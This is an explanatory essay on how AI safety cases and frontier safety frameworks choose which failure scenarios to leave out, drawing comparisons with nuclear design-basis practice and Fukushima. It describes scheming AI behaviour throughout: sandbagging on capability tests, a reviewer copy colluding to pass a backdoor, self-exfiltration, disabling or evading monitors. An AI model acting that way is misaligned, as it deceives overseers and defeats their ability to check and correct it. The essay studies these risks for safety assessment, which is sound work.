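# How AI safety cases decide which failure scenarios are too implausible to address

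## Why every safety case leaves some scenarios out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, military aircraft and offshore energy installations, and AI developers have begun to write something similar for their models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Developers in such industries used to follow set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe, and the reviewer assumes that it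 is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

The basic parts of a safety case are a claim, an argument and evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The claim is that the model has a less than one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model could not do this even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous abilities. The evidence includes test results for each of those abilities, reports from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's performance. The sketch leaves out any route to 1,000 deaths that needs none of the listed abilities, because the tests cover only those abilities.

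A safety case concerns one system, while a frontier safety framework is a company-wide policy stating which severe risks a developer assesses and what it does when a model reaches set levels. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a framework that also provides for risk reports, which periodically assess the catastrophic risk from its models, including those it runs only internally. In the current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not commit sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

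To make such an argument, a developer needs a threat model, which describes how a system could lead to serious harm, including the agent, the means and the outcome. A threat model is divided into pathways, which are specific routes to the harm. In the sabotage threat model in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), an AI system uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic divides this threat model into eight pathways. In one, the system hides backdoors in code to help later misaligned models, and in another it copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.

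Safety cases entered AI policy within about two years. In 2024, researchers outlined what they could look like for AI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a programme of draft cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added versions of the idea to their safety frameworks. Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by a single model in October 2025 and made risk reports a standing requirement in February 2026. During this period, the European Union and California were writing such frameworks into law.

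### Scheming and collusion

Scheming is one of two kinds of failure that are especially hard for safety cases to address. A scheming AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, look for unintended goals of any kind, active concealment and planning over several steps. One of their examples is a system that deliberately does badly on tests of its hacking ability so that its developer classes it as medium risk when its risk is very high.

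Experiments have at least found evidence of concealment. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI agents covertly changed code in simulated high-stakes settings. This result shows that a model will hide an action in a situation researchers have constructed, but not whether it did so because of a lasting goal.

Collusion means that AI systems, or copies of one system, cooperate against the intentions of the people who run them. Suppose one copy of a model checks software that another copy writes. If the checker recognises a harmful change and approves it anyway, the two have colluded. An analyst who examines each part alone can easily miss this. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that developers first assess whether any subsystem could cause a disaster by itself, and wait until the last of six steps to assess whether several could do so together.

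### Why the list cannot be complete

A scenario combines a system, a motive or fault, a means, a target and a moment. Changing any of these produces a different scenario, so nobody can list them all. Interactions alone make the list long. A company with ten AI subsystems has 45 pairs to examine and 1,013 groups of two or more, and Clymer and colleagues consider deployments with millions of running models. They concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy. Users can also make models more capable by adding software around them, called scaffolding, and testers will probably not find the best scaffolding for any given task. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask only that the red team be roughly as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems it is meant to anticipate.

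A developer can avoid listing every scenario, up to a point, by ruling out a whole class at once. If a model cannot keep a plan going for more than an hour, that rules out every scenario that needs a week-long plan, including the ones nobody has imagined. Listing outcomes also helps, since many routes may lead to the same outcome. Clymer and colleagues, for example, split "no catastrophe" into more specific claims, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will not leave the server. These arguments can still leave scenarios out, because the developer could be wrong that no prompt or tool would let the model keep a longer plan going, or that the list includes every outcome that matters.

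Developers also have limited time, so examining remote scenarios leaves less of it for testing likely ones. A developer that tried to treat every scenario equally would treat all of them badly. Anthropic states at the start of its February report that it concentrates on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks. The report covers eight sabotage pathways, followed by a short section headed "Other pathways".

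An excluded scenario differs from a residual risk. Feakins and colleagues describe residual risk in established industries as what remains after a developer has recognised a hazard and reduced it. The developer documents what it did, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An excluded scenario may have no owner and no record in the safety case. Nuclear engineering has a formal boundary for which scenarios to include, called the design basis, which is the set of events that a plant must be shown to withstand. In AI, readers have to infer the boundary from which scenarios the developer chose to argue about.

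### Four ways to leave a scenario out

Suppose a company that sells payroll software lets an AI coding agent work on its product. The agent writes changes and runs the tests, a second copy of the same model reviews each change, and human engineers read only what the reviewer flags. The agent could plant a backdoor in the code that authorises payments, and the reviewer could notice it but not flag it. This scenario would involve both scheming and collusion. If the company's finished safety case contains no safeguard against it, that could have happened in four ways, each of which requires different evidence.

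The scenario may be missing because nobody thought of it. The company's engineers considered bugs, outages, leaked salary data and a dishonest employee with access to the agent, but not the possibility that the writer and the reviewer might act together. Since nobody decided to leave it out, the safety case gives no reason for the omission that a critic could challenge. The company can't offer evidence about a backdoor it never considered, only about how it searched for scenarios. That evidence should cover who drew up the list and by what method, whether any outsiders with a reason to find gaps tried to add to it, and whether the last round of searching still turned up new entries. AISI similarly holds that a red team's failure to find problems counts for something only if there are positive grounds to think the team was capable and well motivated.

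Developers' published policies make only weak commitments to look for unfamiliar kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks between 0 and 10 percent on these commitments, though they assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the 2026 rewrite. Clymer and colleagues worry that safety arguments often omit important threats and that reviewers may not notice, so they want outside experts to write an opposing "risk case". Feakins and colleagues doubt this remedy, pointing out that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases. They also object that much of the AI literature concentrates on the decision to deploy, whereas safety engineers look for hazards from the first design onwards. Concentrating on deployment leaves fewer chances to notice an overlooked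 scenario.

A definition can also put the scenario out of scope. The payroll company might state that its case covers only accidental defects and that the security department handles deliberate sabotage. Or the case might cover only catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues suggest thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as examples, and a theft from a few hundred payrolls would be far less severe. Real documents routinely set such limits. Balesni and colleagues exclude misuse by humans and scheming that is unlikely to be catastrophic. In February 2026, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. Two months later, it excluded honest mistakes and intentional misuse in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview.

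There can be good reasons for a narrow scope, and excluding a scenario does not imply that it is unlikely. But the exclusion needs evidence that somebody else is addressing the scenario. The payroll company should be able to produce the security department's own analysis of a treacherous coding agent. If that department has only considered human intruders, nobody has covered the scenario. The company must also show that people can apply the definition in practice. A planted flaw and a careless one may look identical in the code, so an engineer who finds one may be unable to tell which document covers it. Feakins and colleagues raise a similar problem about severity. They ask whether giving a system a slightly wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides.

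With the remaining two ways, the company does name the scenario and argues that it need not guard against it. Balesni and colleagues offer a formula that helps to keep the arguments apart:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

If any factor is close to zero, so is the product. The formula has no term for a scenario that nobody listed or that a definition excluded, so a low total is no reassurance about that scenario.

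An inability argument holds that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. The payroll company would argue that its agent cannot build such a backdoor and have it work, because the agent loses track of changes that span many files or breaks the tests. Clymer and colleagues require a red team to list the strategies an unrestricted model could use and design substitute tasks that are no harder than those strategies. Here the task might be to plant a flaw in a copy of the payment code. The testers then train the model to succeed at the task, for instance on human demonstrations, because a failure counts as evidence only if the model has had as much help as possible. The company must also argue that the result will hold for as long as it uses the agent, so it must test each new version of the model. It may not count the reviewer's vigilance as part of the agent's inability. An argument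 that depends on the reviewer is an argument about safeguards, and in this scenario the reviewer sides with the agent.

The last possibility is a propensity argument, in which the company grants that its agent could plant the backdoor but argues that it is unlikely to try. To support this, the company needs to observe the agent in many realistic situations, including some where sabotage would be easy and apparently unwatched. It also needs some reason to believe that the agent did not behave well merely because it recognised a test. Rare behaviour is the hardest to rule out. Suppose the company tests the agent on 2,000 changes and then accepts 200,000 a year. An agent that plants a flaw once in 50,000 changes would have about a 96% chance of passing the tests, and would then plant around four flaws a year.

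A propensity argument also tends to depend on an inability argument, because good behaviour is reassuring only if the model could not have faked it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals. It gave three reasons: its training methods seldom produce such goals, its assessment found no sign of them, and the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. Anthropic said that none of the three was sufficient on its own.

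The payroll company could also keep the scenario in its safety case. It could have a model from another developer review the changes, or have engineers read every change to the payment code, and then argue that these measures would catch a backdoor even if the agent tried to plant one. Anthropic (2025) allowed for this kind of argument in its pilot report, which sorted the reassurance for each pathway under capability, propensity and detection. Relying on detection takes engineers' time for as long as the agent is in use, which gives a company a reason to prefer arguments from capability or propensity.

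## What "design basis" means in nuclear engineering

A nuclear plant must withstand every event in its design basis. Events beyond the design basis are those the designers judged too unlikely to include, though a plant may still have other protections against them. Operators have a financial interest in which events are included, because each one may require pumps, walls or backup generators that they must maintain for decades.

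In Britain, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use a published set of principles to judge whether an operator's safety case is adequate. The latest edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), is a consultation draft, and the final text is due by the end of the year.

### How engineers build a design basis

The operator begins by listing initiating events, meaning anything that could start an accident, such as a pump that stops, a pipe that breaks, a flood or a technician's mistake. ONR expects the list to cover every operating state of the plant and all credible combinations of hazards. The operator can screen out hazards at this stage but has to justify it.

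Next, engineers estimate how often each event will occur. For faults in the plant, they use a best estimate based on operating records and component tests where these exist.

Under the draft, the operator can then leave out plant faults, man-made hazards and hazards that arise on the site, such as fires, if it expects them less than about once in 100,000 years. For earthquakes, floods and other natural hazards, the operator picks a severity that it expects to be exceeded only once in 10,000 to 100,000 years, with a margin for uncertainty. The previous edition set this frequency at once in 10,000 years, on conservative assumptions. A once-in-10,000-years flood has about a 0.6% chance of striking a given plant during sixty years of operation.

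The design basis also depends on the size of the possible harm, which ONR measures as a radiation dose in millisieverts (mSv). The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources. A fault that could occur more than once in 1,000 years belongs in the design basis if it could give someone off site more than 1 mSv with no safeguards working. The limit rises to 10 mSv for faults between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and to 100 mSv for those between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years. Separate limits protect workers on the site. The table applies the off-site limits to four invented events.

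| Event | Expected frequency | Off-site dose without safeguards | Dose limit at that frequency | In the design basis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling pump stops | 1 in 50 years | 5 mSv | 1 mSv | Yes |
| Small leak | 1 in 200 years | 0.3 mSv | 1 mSv | No |
| Main pipe breaks | 1 in 20,000 years | 300 mSv | 100 mSv | Yes |
| Crane drops a heavy load on stored fuel | 1 in 500,000 years | 2,000 mSv | None (too rare) | No |

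Finally, the operator has to show that the plant survives the events left on the list, under pessimistic assumptions. It has to assume the worst single failure anywhere in the safety equipment, the worst combination of equipment that the rules allow to be out for maintenance, and the least favourable permitted state of the plant when the event begins. It can't assume that ordinary equipment will help. It can count on action by its staff only if they would have enough time and information, and suitable training.

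Engineers also consider the failures that could follow each event. For plants with large hazards, ONR's typical cut-off for a whole sequence is one in ten million a year. Suppose the main pipe in the table breaks and the emergency pump then fails to start, as it does once in every 100 attempts. This sequence has a frequency of one in two million a year, so the plant must withstand it, perhaps by having a second pump. If that pump fails equally often, the frequency of a break followed by the failure of both pumps is one in 200 million a year, well below the cut-off. That figure is valid only if the pumps fail independently, and a flooded pump room would stop both.

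An analyst could easily manipulate a list like this by dividing the main pipe into six sections and entering a break in each as a separate event. Each break would then be expected once in 120,000 years, and all six would drop off the list, though the pipe would be no safer. ONR therefore tells operators not to avoid the requirements by subdividing similar events. It also expects them to look for "cliff edges", where a small change in an assumption would make the consequences much worse.

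### From credible accidents to frequency bands

Early regulators asked experts which accidents were credible enough to address. Under American siting rules from 1962, applicants were expected to assume a release of radioactive material at least as hazardous as that from any accident "considered credible". Engineers called the worst such accident the maximum credible accident, and typically used the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. This gave designers a definite target but no way to settle disagreements about what was credible.

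In a 1967 paper, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority argued that no logical test separated credible accidents from incredible ones, and that an "incredible" accident was often a combination of ordinary events. He proposed plotting the frequency of each accident against the size of its release, and requiring larger releases to be rarer. In 1975, the *Reactor Safety Study*, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), estimated the frequency and size of releases for whole reactors. It found that small pipe breaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that had dominated design. Four years later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

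British regulators kept both approaches. The 1992 edition of their *Safety assessment principles for nuclear plants* already lists design basis accidents, severe accidents and probabilistic assessment separately in its table of contents.

For new kinds of reactor, American applicants can now use explicit frequency bands. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote the method, known as NEI 18-04. As NEI (2021) notes, the NRC endorsed it in a regulatory guide. It sorts sequences of events by their average frequency per plant per year:

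- Anticipated operational occurrences: once in 100 years or more often.
- Design basis events: between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years.
- Beyond design basis events: between once in 10,000 and once in two million years.

The applicant still has to analyse events in the lowest band and compare their doses with a limit. Even for events below that band, the applicant checks for cliff edges. The British and American figures aren't directly comparable, because the British limit of once in 100,000 years applies to the initiating event and the American bands apply to the whole sequence of events. In the American scheme, an event can be "beyond design basis" and still be part of the basis on which the NRC grants a licence.

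Using numerical frequencies still requires expert judgement. Large pipe breaks are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency from operating records alone. A data sheet from Idaho National Laboratory (INL) takes its figure for one type of reactor from a panel of experts, who combined service history with models of how pipes crack. Earthquake loads are also hard to estimate. The engineer Peter Ford points out that nobody has tied any recorded British earthquake to a particular fault, and argues that the traditional design process wrongly assumes that engineers can calculate such loads from first principles. Where there is no usable frequency, ONR still allows the operator to use a "maximum credible event" instead, if the operator justifies it.

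Regulators can also revise the numbers. Operators looking for initiating faults can disregard any whose possible doses are too small to count as significant. The 2026 draft raises that threshold for people off site from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv. ONR (2026) says the change brings the threshold up to modern standards and is meant to focus inspectors' attention on larger risks.

### What happens to events beyond the design basis

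The crane accident in the table fell outside the design basis because of its low frequency, but it could give someone off site a dose of 2,000 mSv. In Britain, any sequence that could exceed 100 mSv off site counts as a severe accident, and operators of the most hazardous plants have to analyse such accidents separately. ONR says they should not dismiss a severe accident "on frequency grounds alone". Its reasons are that the earlier analysis may be wrong or incomplete, an event may be worse than anyone assumed, and a safeguard may fail in an unpredicted way. In separate guidance, ONR asks for equipment and procedures to stop such accidents from progressing or to limit the harm.

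The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose standards national regulators draw on, uses the term "design extension conditions" for accidents outside the traditional design basis that designers must still consider. For example, a plant might lose both its grid connection and all its emergency generators. Designers can use realistic assumptions for these accidents instead of pessimistic ones, so they need not add the worst single failure or assume that a pump is out for repair. IAEA's *Draft Safety Guide DS508* (2022) traces the requirement to a 2012 design standard and its 2016 revision, which also introduced provisions for connecting portable power supplies.

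The same standard requires designers to have "practically eliminated" any sequence that could lead to an early or large radioactive release. An early release would reach people before emergency services could protect them, and a large one would require protective measures with no limit in area or time. The IAEA later published a separate guide to both concepts, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*.

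Sequences with the worst outcomes must meet the most demanding standard for exclusion. To practically eliminate one, a designer must show either that it is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. The IAEA's definition gives no number for "extremely unlikely". Under ONR's version, a low calculated frequency isn't enough, and the designer must also point to suitable safety measures at several stages, from preventing the first fault to controlling a severe accident. For a hydrogen explosion inside the reactor building, these might include devices that burn off the gas before it builds up.

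### Fukushima Daiichi

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 began with a tsunami beyond the plant's design basis. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the plant in the 1960s, it assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. A new calculation method raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002, and an update in 2009 raised it to 6.1.

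TEPCO also had much higher estimates. Government seismologists had concluded in 2002 that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off that coast. In 2008, TEPCO staff modelled such an earthquake off Fukushima and obtained a maximum of 15.7 metres. A separate calculation, based on a tsunami that struck the region in 869, gave about 9 metres. The company asked a committee of civil engineers to study the question further and did not raise its defences in the meantime. It told the regulator about the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011.

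The tsunami arrived four days later. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the reference level, and the water around them reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres above that same level. The reactors had shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel still needed cooling. The flood disabled all but one of the working emergency generators, along with switchgear and many of the batteries, and three reactor cores melted. This was the kind of cliff edge that ONR now asks operators to look for, because the main buildings could tolerate a 9-metre tsunami far better than an 11-metre one.

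The tsunami was beyond the plant's design basis, but that doesn't establish that it was extraordinarily rare. One large tsunami in about 1,150 years gave no reason to think that such waves came less often than once in 10,000 years. Critics have therefore argued that the design basis itself was wrong. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed the company, the regulators and the government.

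Regulators then required more preparation for events beyond the design basis and, in some places, changed the design basis itself. In 2013, Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority made previously voluntary measures against severe accidents compulsory and required operators to design for tsunamis larger than any on record at their site. In Britain, ONR revised its principles in 2014, partly to clarify what it expected for hazards beyond the design basis.

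In 2012 the NRC ordered operators of American plants to prepare to cool their fuel without their normal power supplies, using portable pumps and generators if necessary. It made this a permanent rule in 2019. The agency's staff had proposed that the preparations must also cope with the larger floods and earthquakes that operators had identified when they reassessed their sites, but the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The rule therefore requires operators to prepare for events beyond the design basis in general, but not for every larger hazard they have since identified.

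### Attackers and the design basis threat

A table of frequencies cannot cover deliberate attacks, because attackers choose when to strike and look for the weakest point. Guards who deter them at one gate may send them to another. Past attacks are also a poor guide to how often the next group will try. Regulators therefore specify by policy an attacker that the plant must defeat, and this specification is called the design basis threat.

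In the American version, which the NRC last revised substantially in 2007, the attackers are well trained, willing to kill or die, and able to strike in several groups at once. They may have a vehicle bomb or mount a cyberattack, and an insider may help them by passing on information or disabling alarms. The public regulation leaves out the number of attackers and the details of their weapons. About every three years, the NRC tests each plant's guards against a mock assault.

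Since 1967, the regulation has also exempted American reactor operators from having to build in protection against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The question arose when an opponent of a proposed plant in Florida argued that it should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The regulator reasoned that defending the country is the government's job and that a private company could not design a plant to resist a foreign military. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

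That exclusion is based on who is responsible for defending against an attack, not on how likely one is. It is defensible as long as the armed forces actually cover the risk. In 2009, by contrast, the NRC required designers of new reactors to assess a deliberate crash by a large commercial aircraft and add practical protections, though it still classed the crash as beyond the design basis.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

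Few AI developers, if any, describe their own exclusions as a design basis. The comparison comes from analysts. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) defines "design basis" as the worst environmental challenges that a system must address. It also mentions "design basis threats," and presents both terms as usage from other industries. A forum post, *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, uses nuclear risk assessment to illustrate a safety case that rests on a mature science.

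Some nuclear engineering practices don't depend on event frequencies and would transfer directly to AI safety cases. The payroll company in the earlier example could list the scenarios it considered and give the reason for each exclusion. It could assess "the agent plants a backdoor" as one scenario rather than splitting it into a dozen kinds of backdoor and calling each one too unlikely to matter. It could also ask what would happen if an exclusion proved wrong, and keep a way to stop payments and restore an older version of the code.

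Numerical risk estimates are harder to transfer to AI. American analysts can use reports of unplanned reactor shutdowns since 1988 to estimate how often various disturbances occur. Nobody has a comparable record of sabotage by AI systems, and a record for one model might be of little use in predicting how its successor will behave. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three systems-safety methods to a coding agent that a leading AI company runs internally. The paper identified hazardous scenarios that current frameworks do not address, but did not attempt a definitive risk assessment because that would need operational data that companies do not publish.

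More testing alone would not close this gap. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that an event happens less than once in 100,000 years, an engineer would need about 300,000 years of operation without the event. Nuclear engineers avoid this by dividing an accident into steps, such as a pipe break and a pump failure, and estimating the probability of each step separately. The formula from Balesni and colleagues has the same structure, multiplying three probabilities to estimate the risk from scheming. But pumps fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and no similar count exists for any of the formula's three terms.

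The setting is also harder to define. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) starts from the first steps of ordinary safety assurance. Engineers draw a boundary around the system, state its operating conditions, and usually consider harm from intended use but not adversarial use. They can draw the boundary so tightly that they miss risks they are responsible for, or so widely that they take on risks they can't control. Long, a doctoral student in the safety assurance group at the University of York, argues that anyone who tries to apply these methods to advanced AI immediately meets unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and their goals are.

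His argument does not settle how much an engineer can do before solving those problems. The payroll company can at least limit which files and accounts its agent can reach, much as a reactor designer fixes the site and the fuel. But the developer of a general-purpose assistant does not know what users will ask of it or what software they will connect to it. Scheming also blurs the distinction between intended and adversarial use, because the system itself can be the adversary even when a user employs it exactly as intended.

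A hazard of this kind may also adapt to the safeguards. A scheming model that knows how a monitor works could choose actions that the monitor misses, whereas a flood doesn't get higher because an operator has built a wall. Training can have a similar effect without any planning by the model. If developers penalise only the misconduct that a monitor catches, the remaining misconduct may be the kind the monitor can't detect. An estimate of how often the model misbehaved before that training would then no longer apply.

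For scheming, the closest nuclear counterpart is therefore the insider in the design basis threat. A developer could specify the knowledge, access and skill a hostile model would have, and then test whether the safeguards would stop it. This avoids having to estimate how often models turn hostile, but it still requires a sound estimate of what the model can do. A nuclear regulator can base its imagined attackers on what intelligence agencies know about real groups, whereas an AI developer has to learn much of this by testing the model, and a scheming model would have a reason to do badly on those tests.

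## How a threat model gets into a developer's framework

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each choose which threats to address using written criteria that include words such as "plausible", "severe" and "foreseeable". Their frameworks give no numerical cutoff, whereas nuclear regulators publish the frequency below which an operator can leave an event out of the design basis. A developer sets capability thresholds only for the threats it selects. If it leaves a threat out, its framework doesn't require it to add safeguards or hold back a model because of that threat, whatever the test results.

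### The four tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria, and OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all of them:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
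- Net new: the tools available in 2021 would not have let the same kind of attacker do the same harm at the same scale and cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to put it right.

This version dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

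OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of them needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Capabilities that miss one or more of the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm go into the research categories. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these, but sets no thresholds.

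This second group includes much of what would make a scheming model dangerous, such as sandbagging, long-range autonomy, and "undermining safeguards", which OpenAI defines to include deception and colluding with oversight models. If testers find that a model undermines safeguards, OpenAI suggests requiring a safeguards case that holds up despite this, but only if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked area. A model skilled at deceiving its monitors but below High in all three areas would not trigger that response.

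Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses four of the same criteria, and OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier Meta framework partly informed its own list. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but under "plausible" it asks for at least one threat scenario that testers can simulate. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling how we build* announced the section on loss of control as new.

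Loss of control would be hard to simulate from beginning to end, so Meta concentrates on an earlier stage, where testers can check, for example, whether a model will disable a monitor. It treats losing the ability to evaluate a model before release, or to monitor it in operation, as a catastrophic outcome in itself. Meta doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow, because it considers many of them unforeseeable, and instead assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually result.

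In its February 2026 report, Anthropic ranks threats rather than passing or failing them, and gives priority to those that combine high potential damage with high likelihood. AI must also have a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions contribute. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It gives higher priority to threats that would give little early warning, and to those where the work would help with other priority threats. It sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally.

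Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. That set becomes a Critical Capability Level. The framework does not specify how likely a path has to be to count as a main one. A staff member at GovAI, a research organisation, similarly argues in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company could better justify the levels it has chosen.

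| Developer | How likely must the harm be? | Must testers be able to measure it? | Where does misalignment belong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A causal path must exist | Yes, for tracked categories | Mostly in research categories |
| Meta | A causal path must exist | Testers must be able to simulate a scenario | In "loss of control", one of three risk areas |
| Anthropic | High, weighed together with damage | Not a criterion | In sabotage, a priority threat |
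| Google DeepMind | A "main foreseeable" path | Not stated | In a joint area with AI research |

### What each criterion keeps out

OpenAI's "plausible" criterion requires a path to harm but sets no minimum probability. An imaginative analyst could find a path to almost any disaster, so the criterion alone excludes little. It mainly excludes harms that people fear without being able to explain how they would happen.

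The "measurable" criterion can exclude a danger that is quite likely, because measurability depends on testers' methods, and a capability can do harm even if nobody has a good test for it. The criterion still has a sensible rationale, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological weapons among its research categories partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

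Scheming is a more awkward case because a model that deliberately does badly on tests, known as sandbagging, is harder to measure. A measurability criterion could therefore exclude the risk because the model had succeeded in hiding its abilities. One of OpenAI's proposed responses to sandbagging avoids this by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could do if it tried, much like ONR's "maximum credible event".

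"Net new" excludes old dangers, however serious. A dishonest engineer could have planted the payroll company's backdoor in 2021, so on a strict reading the harm is not new. But an AI agent might plant backdoors in thousands of companies at almost no cost, and both OpenAI and Meta count a change in scale or cost as new. Meta therefore includes fraud and scams, which are old crimes, when automation makes them much cheaper to run at scale. OpenAI's example of a 2021 baseline also keeps the point of comparison fixed. If developers compared each model only with the one before, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any of them counting as new.

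The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes damage that builds up slowly and people could partly repair. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will not meet its criteria for this reason, and says that other safety processes deal with them.

Anthropic's comparison with history is weak for a different reason. It works well for a threat such as terrorism, where there are past attacks to examine, but AI systems have almost no history of sabotaging their developers, so analysts have to decide what to compare them with. Human insiders are one candidate, but analysts can learn little from their record about an AI system that runs as thousands of copies.

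Some exclusions rest on grounds that appear in none of these lists. Anthropic explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from its protections for model weights, because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". That reason concerns what Anthropic can afford or manage, and is no evidence that such an attack is improbable. The American nuclear exemption for foreign attacks at least left the defence to the government. Google DeepMind has a more reassuring reason for requiring no extra measures against misuse by its own insiders, since it judges that background checks and access restrictions already address the risk.

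### Plausible on an assumption about capability

Anthropic justifies prioritizing sabotage by the size and plausibility of the harm. On size, it prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by at least half. Suppose successful sabotage would raise the chance of such a catastrophe from 2% to 3%. Anthropic reasons that the expected harm from the sabotage is then about half the expected harm from the catastrophe, since the added percentage point is half of the original two. This calculation assumes that the sabotage succeeds. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the ratio would fall to a twentieth.

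Anthropic calls the impact "at least plausible if we assume AI capabilities" close to those of its own research scientists. It expects that organisations would routinely give such models significant technical work with very little human oversight. It considers the same impact very unlikely for models that can't reliably carry out complex tasks and whose work people constantly check.

The reasoning separates two probabilities:

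P(harm) = P(models reach the assumed capability) × P(harm, if they do)

Anthropic's statement about plausibility concerns only the second term. A developer that applies the test this way can't drop a threat merely because its current model is too weak to carry it out. It has to include the threat and argue that the model is too weak in its report, where readers can check the argument. Anthropic did this in February, when it kept sabotage as a priority while rating the current risk "very low but not negligible".

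A conditional test can also admit too many scenarios. Almost any harm is plausible if one assumes a capable enough model, so the assumption needs to be specific and reasonably close to being met. Anthropic's assumption is fairly specific and has become less hypothetical. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, that an internal model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had made available to selected customers, scored 50.3%.

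### Persuasion in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the ability of models to change what people believe or do, when it revised its framework in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria or its definition of severe harm. It did not go through the five criteria one by one. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI assigned persuasion to other policies, including restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

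Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the revision as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

Persuasion arguably meets the fifth criterion, which requires harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable. An influence campaign before an election may take months, but few countries would hold the vote again, so the harm could be irremediable. OpenAI has a stronger argument for excluding persuasion on grounds of severity. It defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, and a manipulated election might cause none that anyone could trace to a model. That would justify leaving persuasion out of this particular framework, however likely large-scale manipulation may be.

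Google DeepMind considered similar facts but kept harmful manipulation in its framework, with a critical level that it labels exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. The company notes that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, but it uses these points only to argue against very costly security measures.

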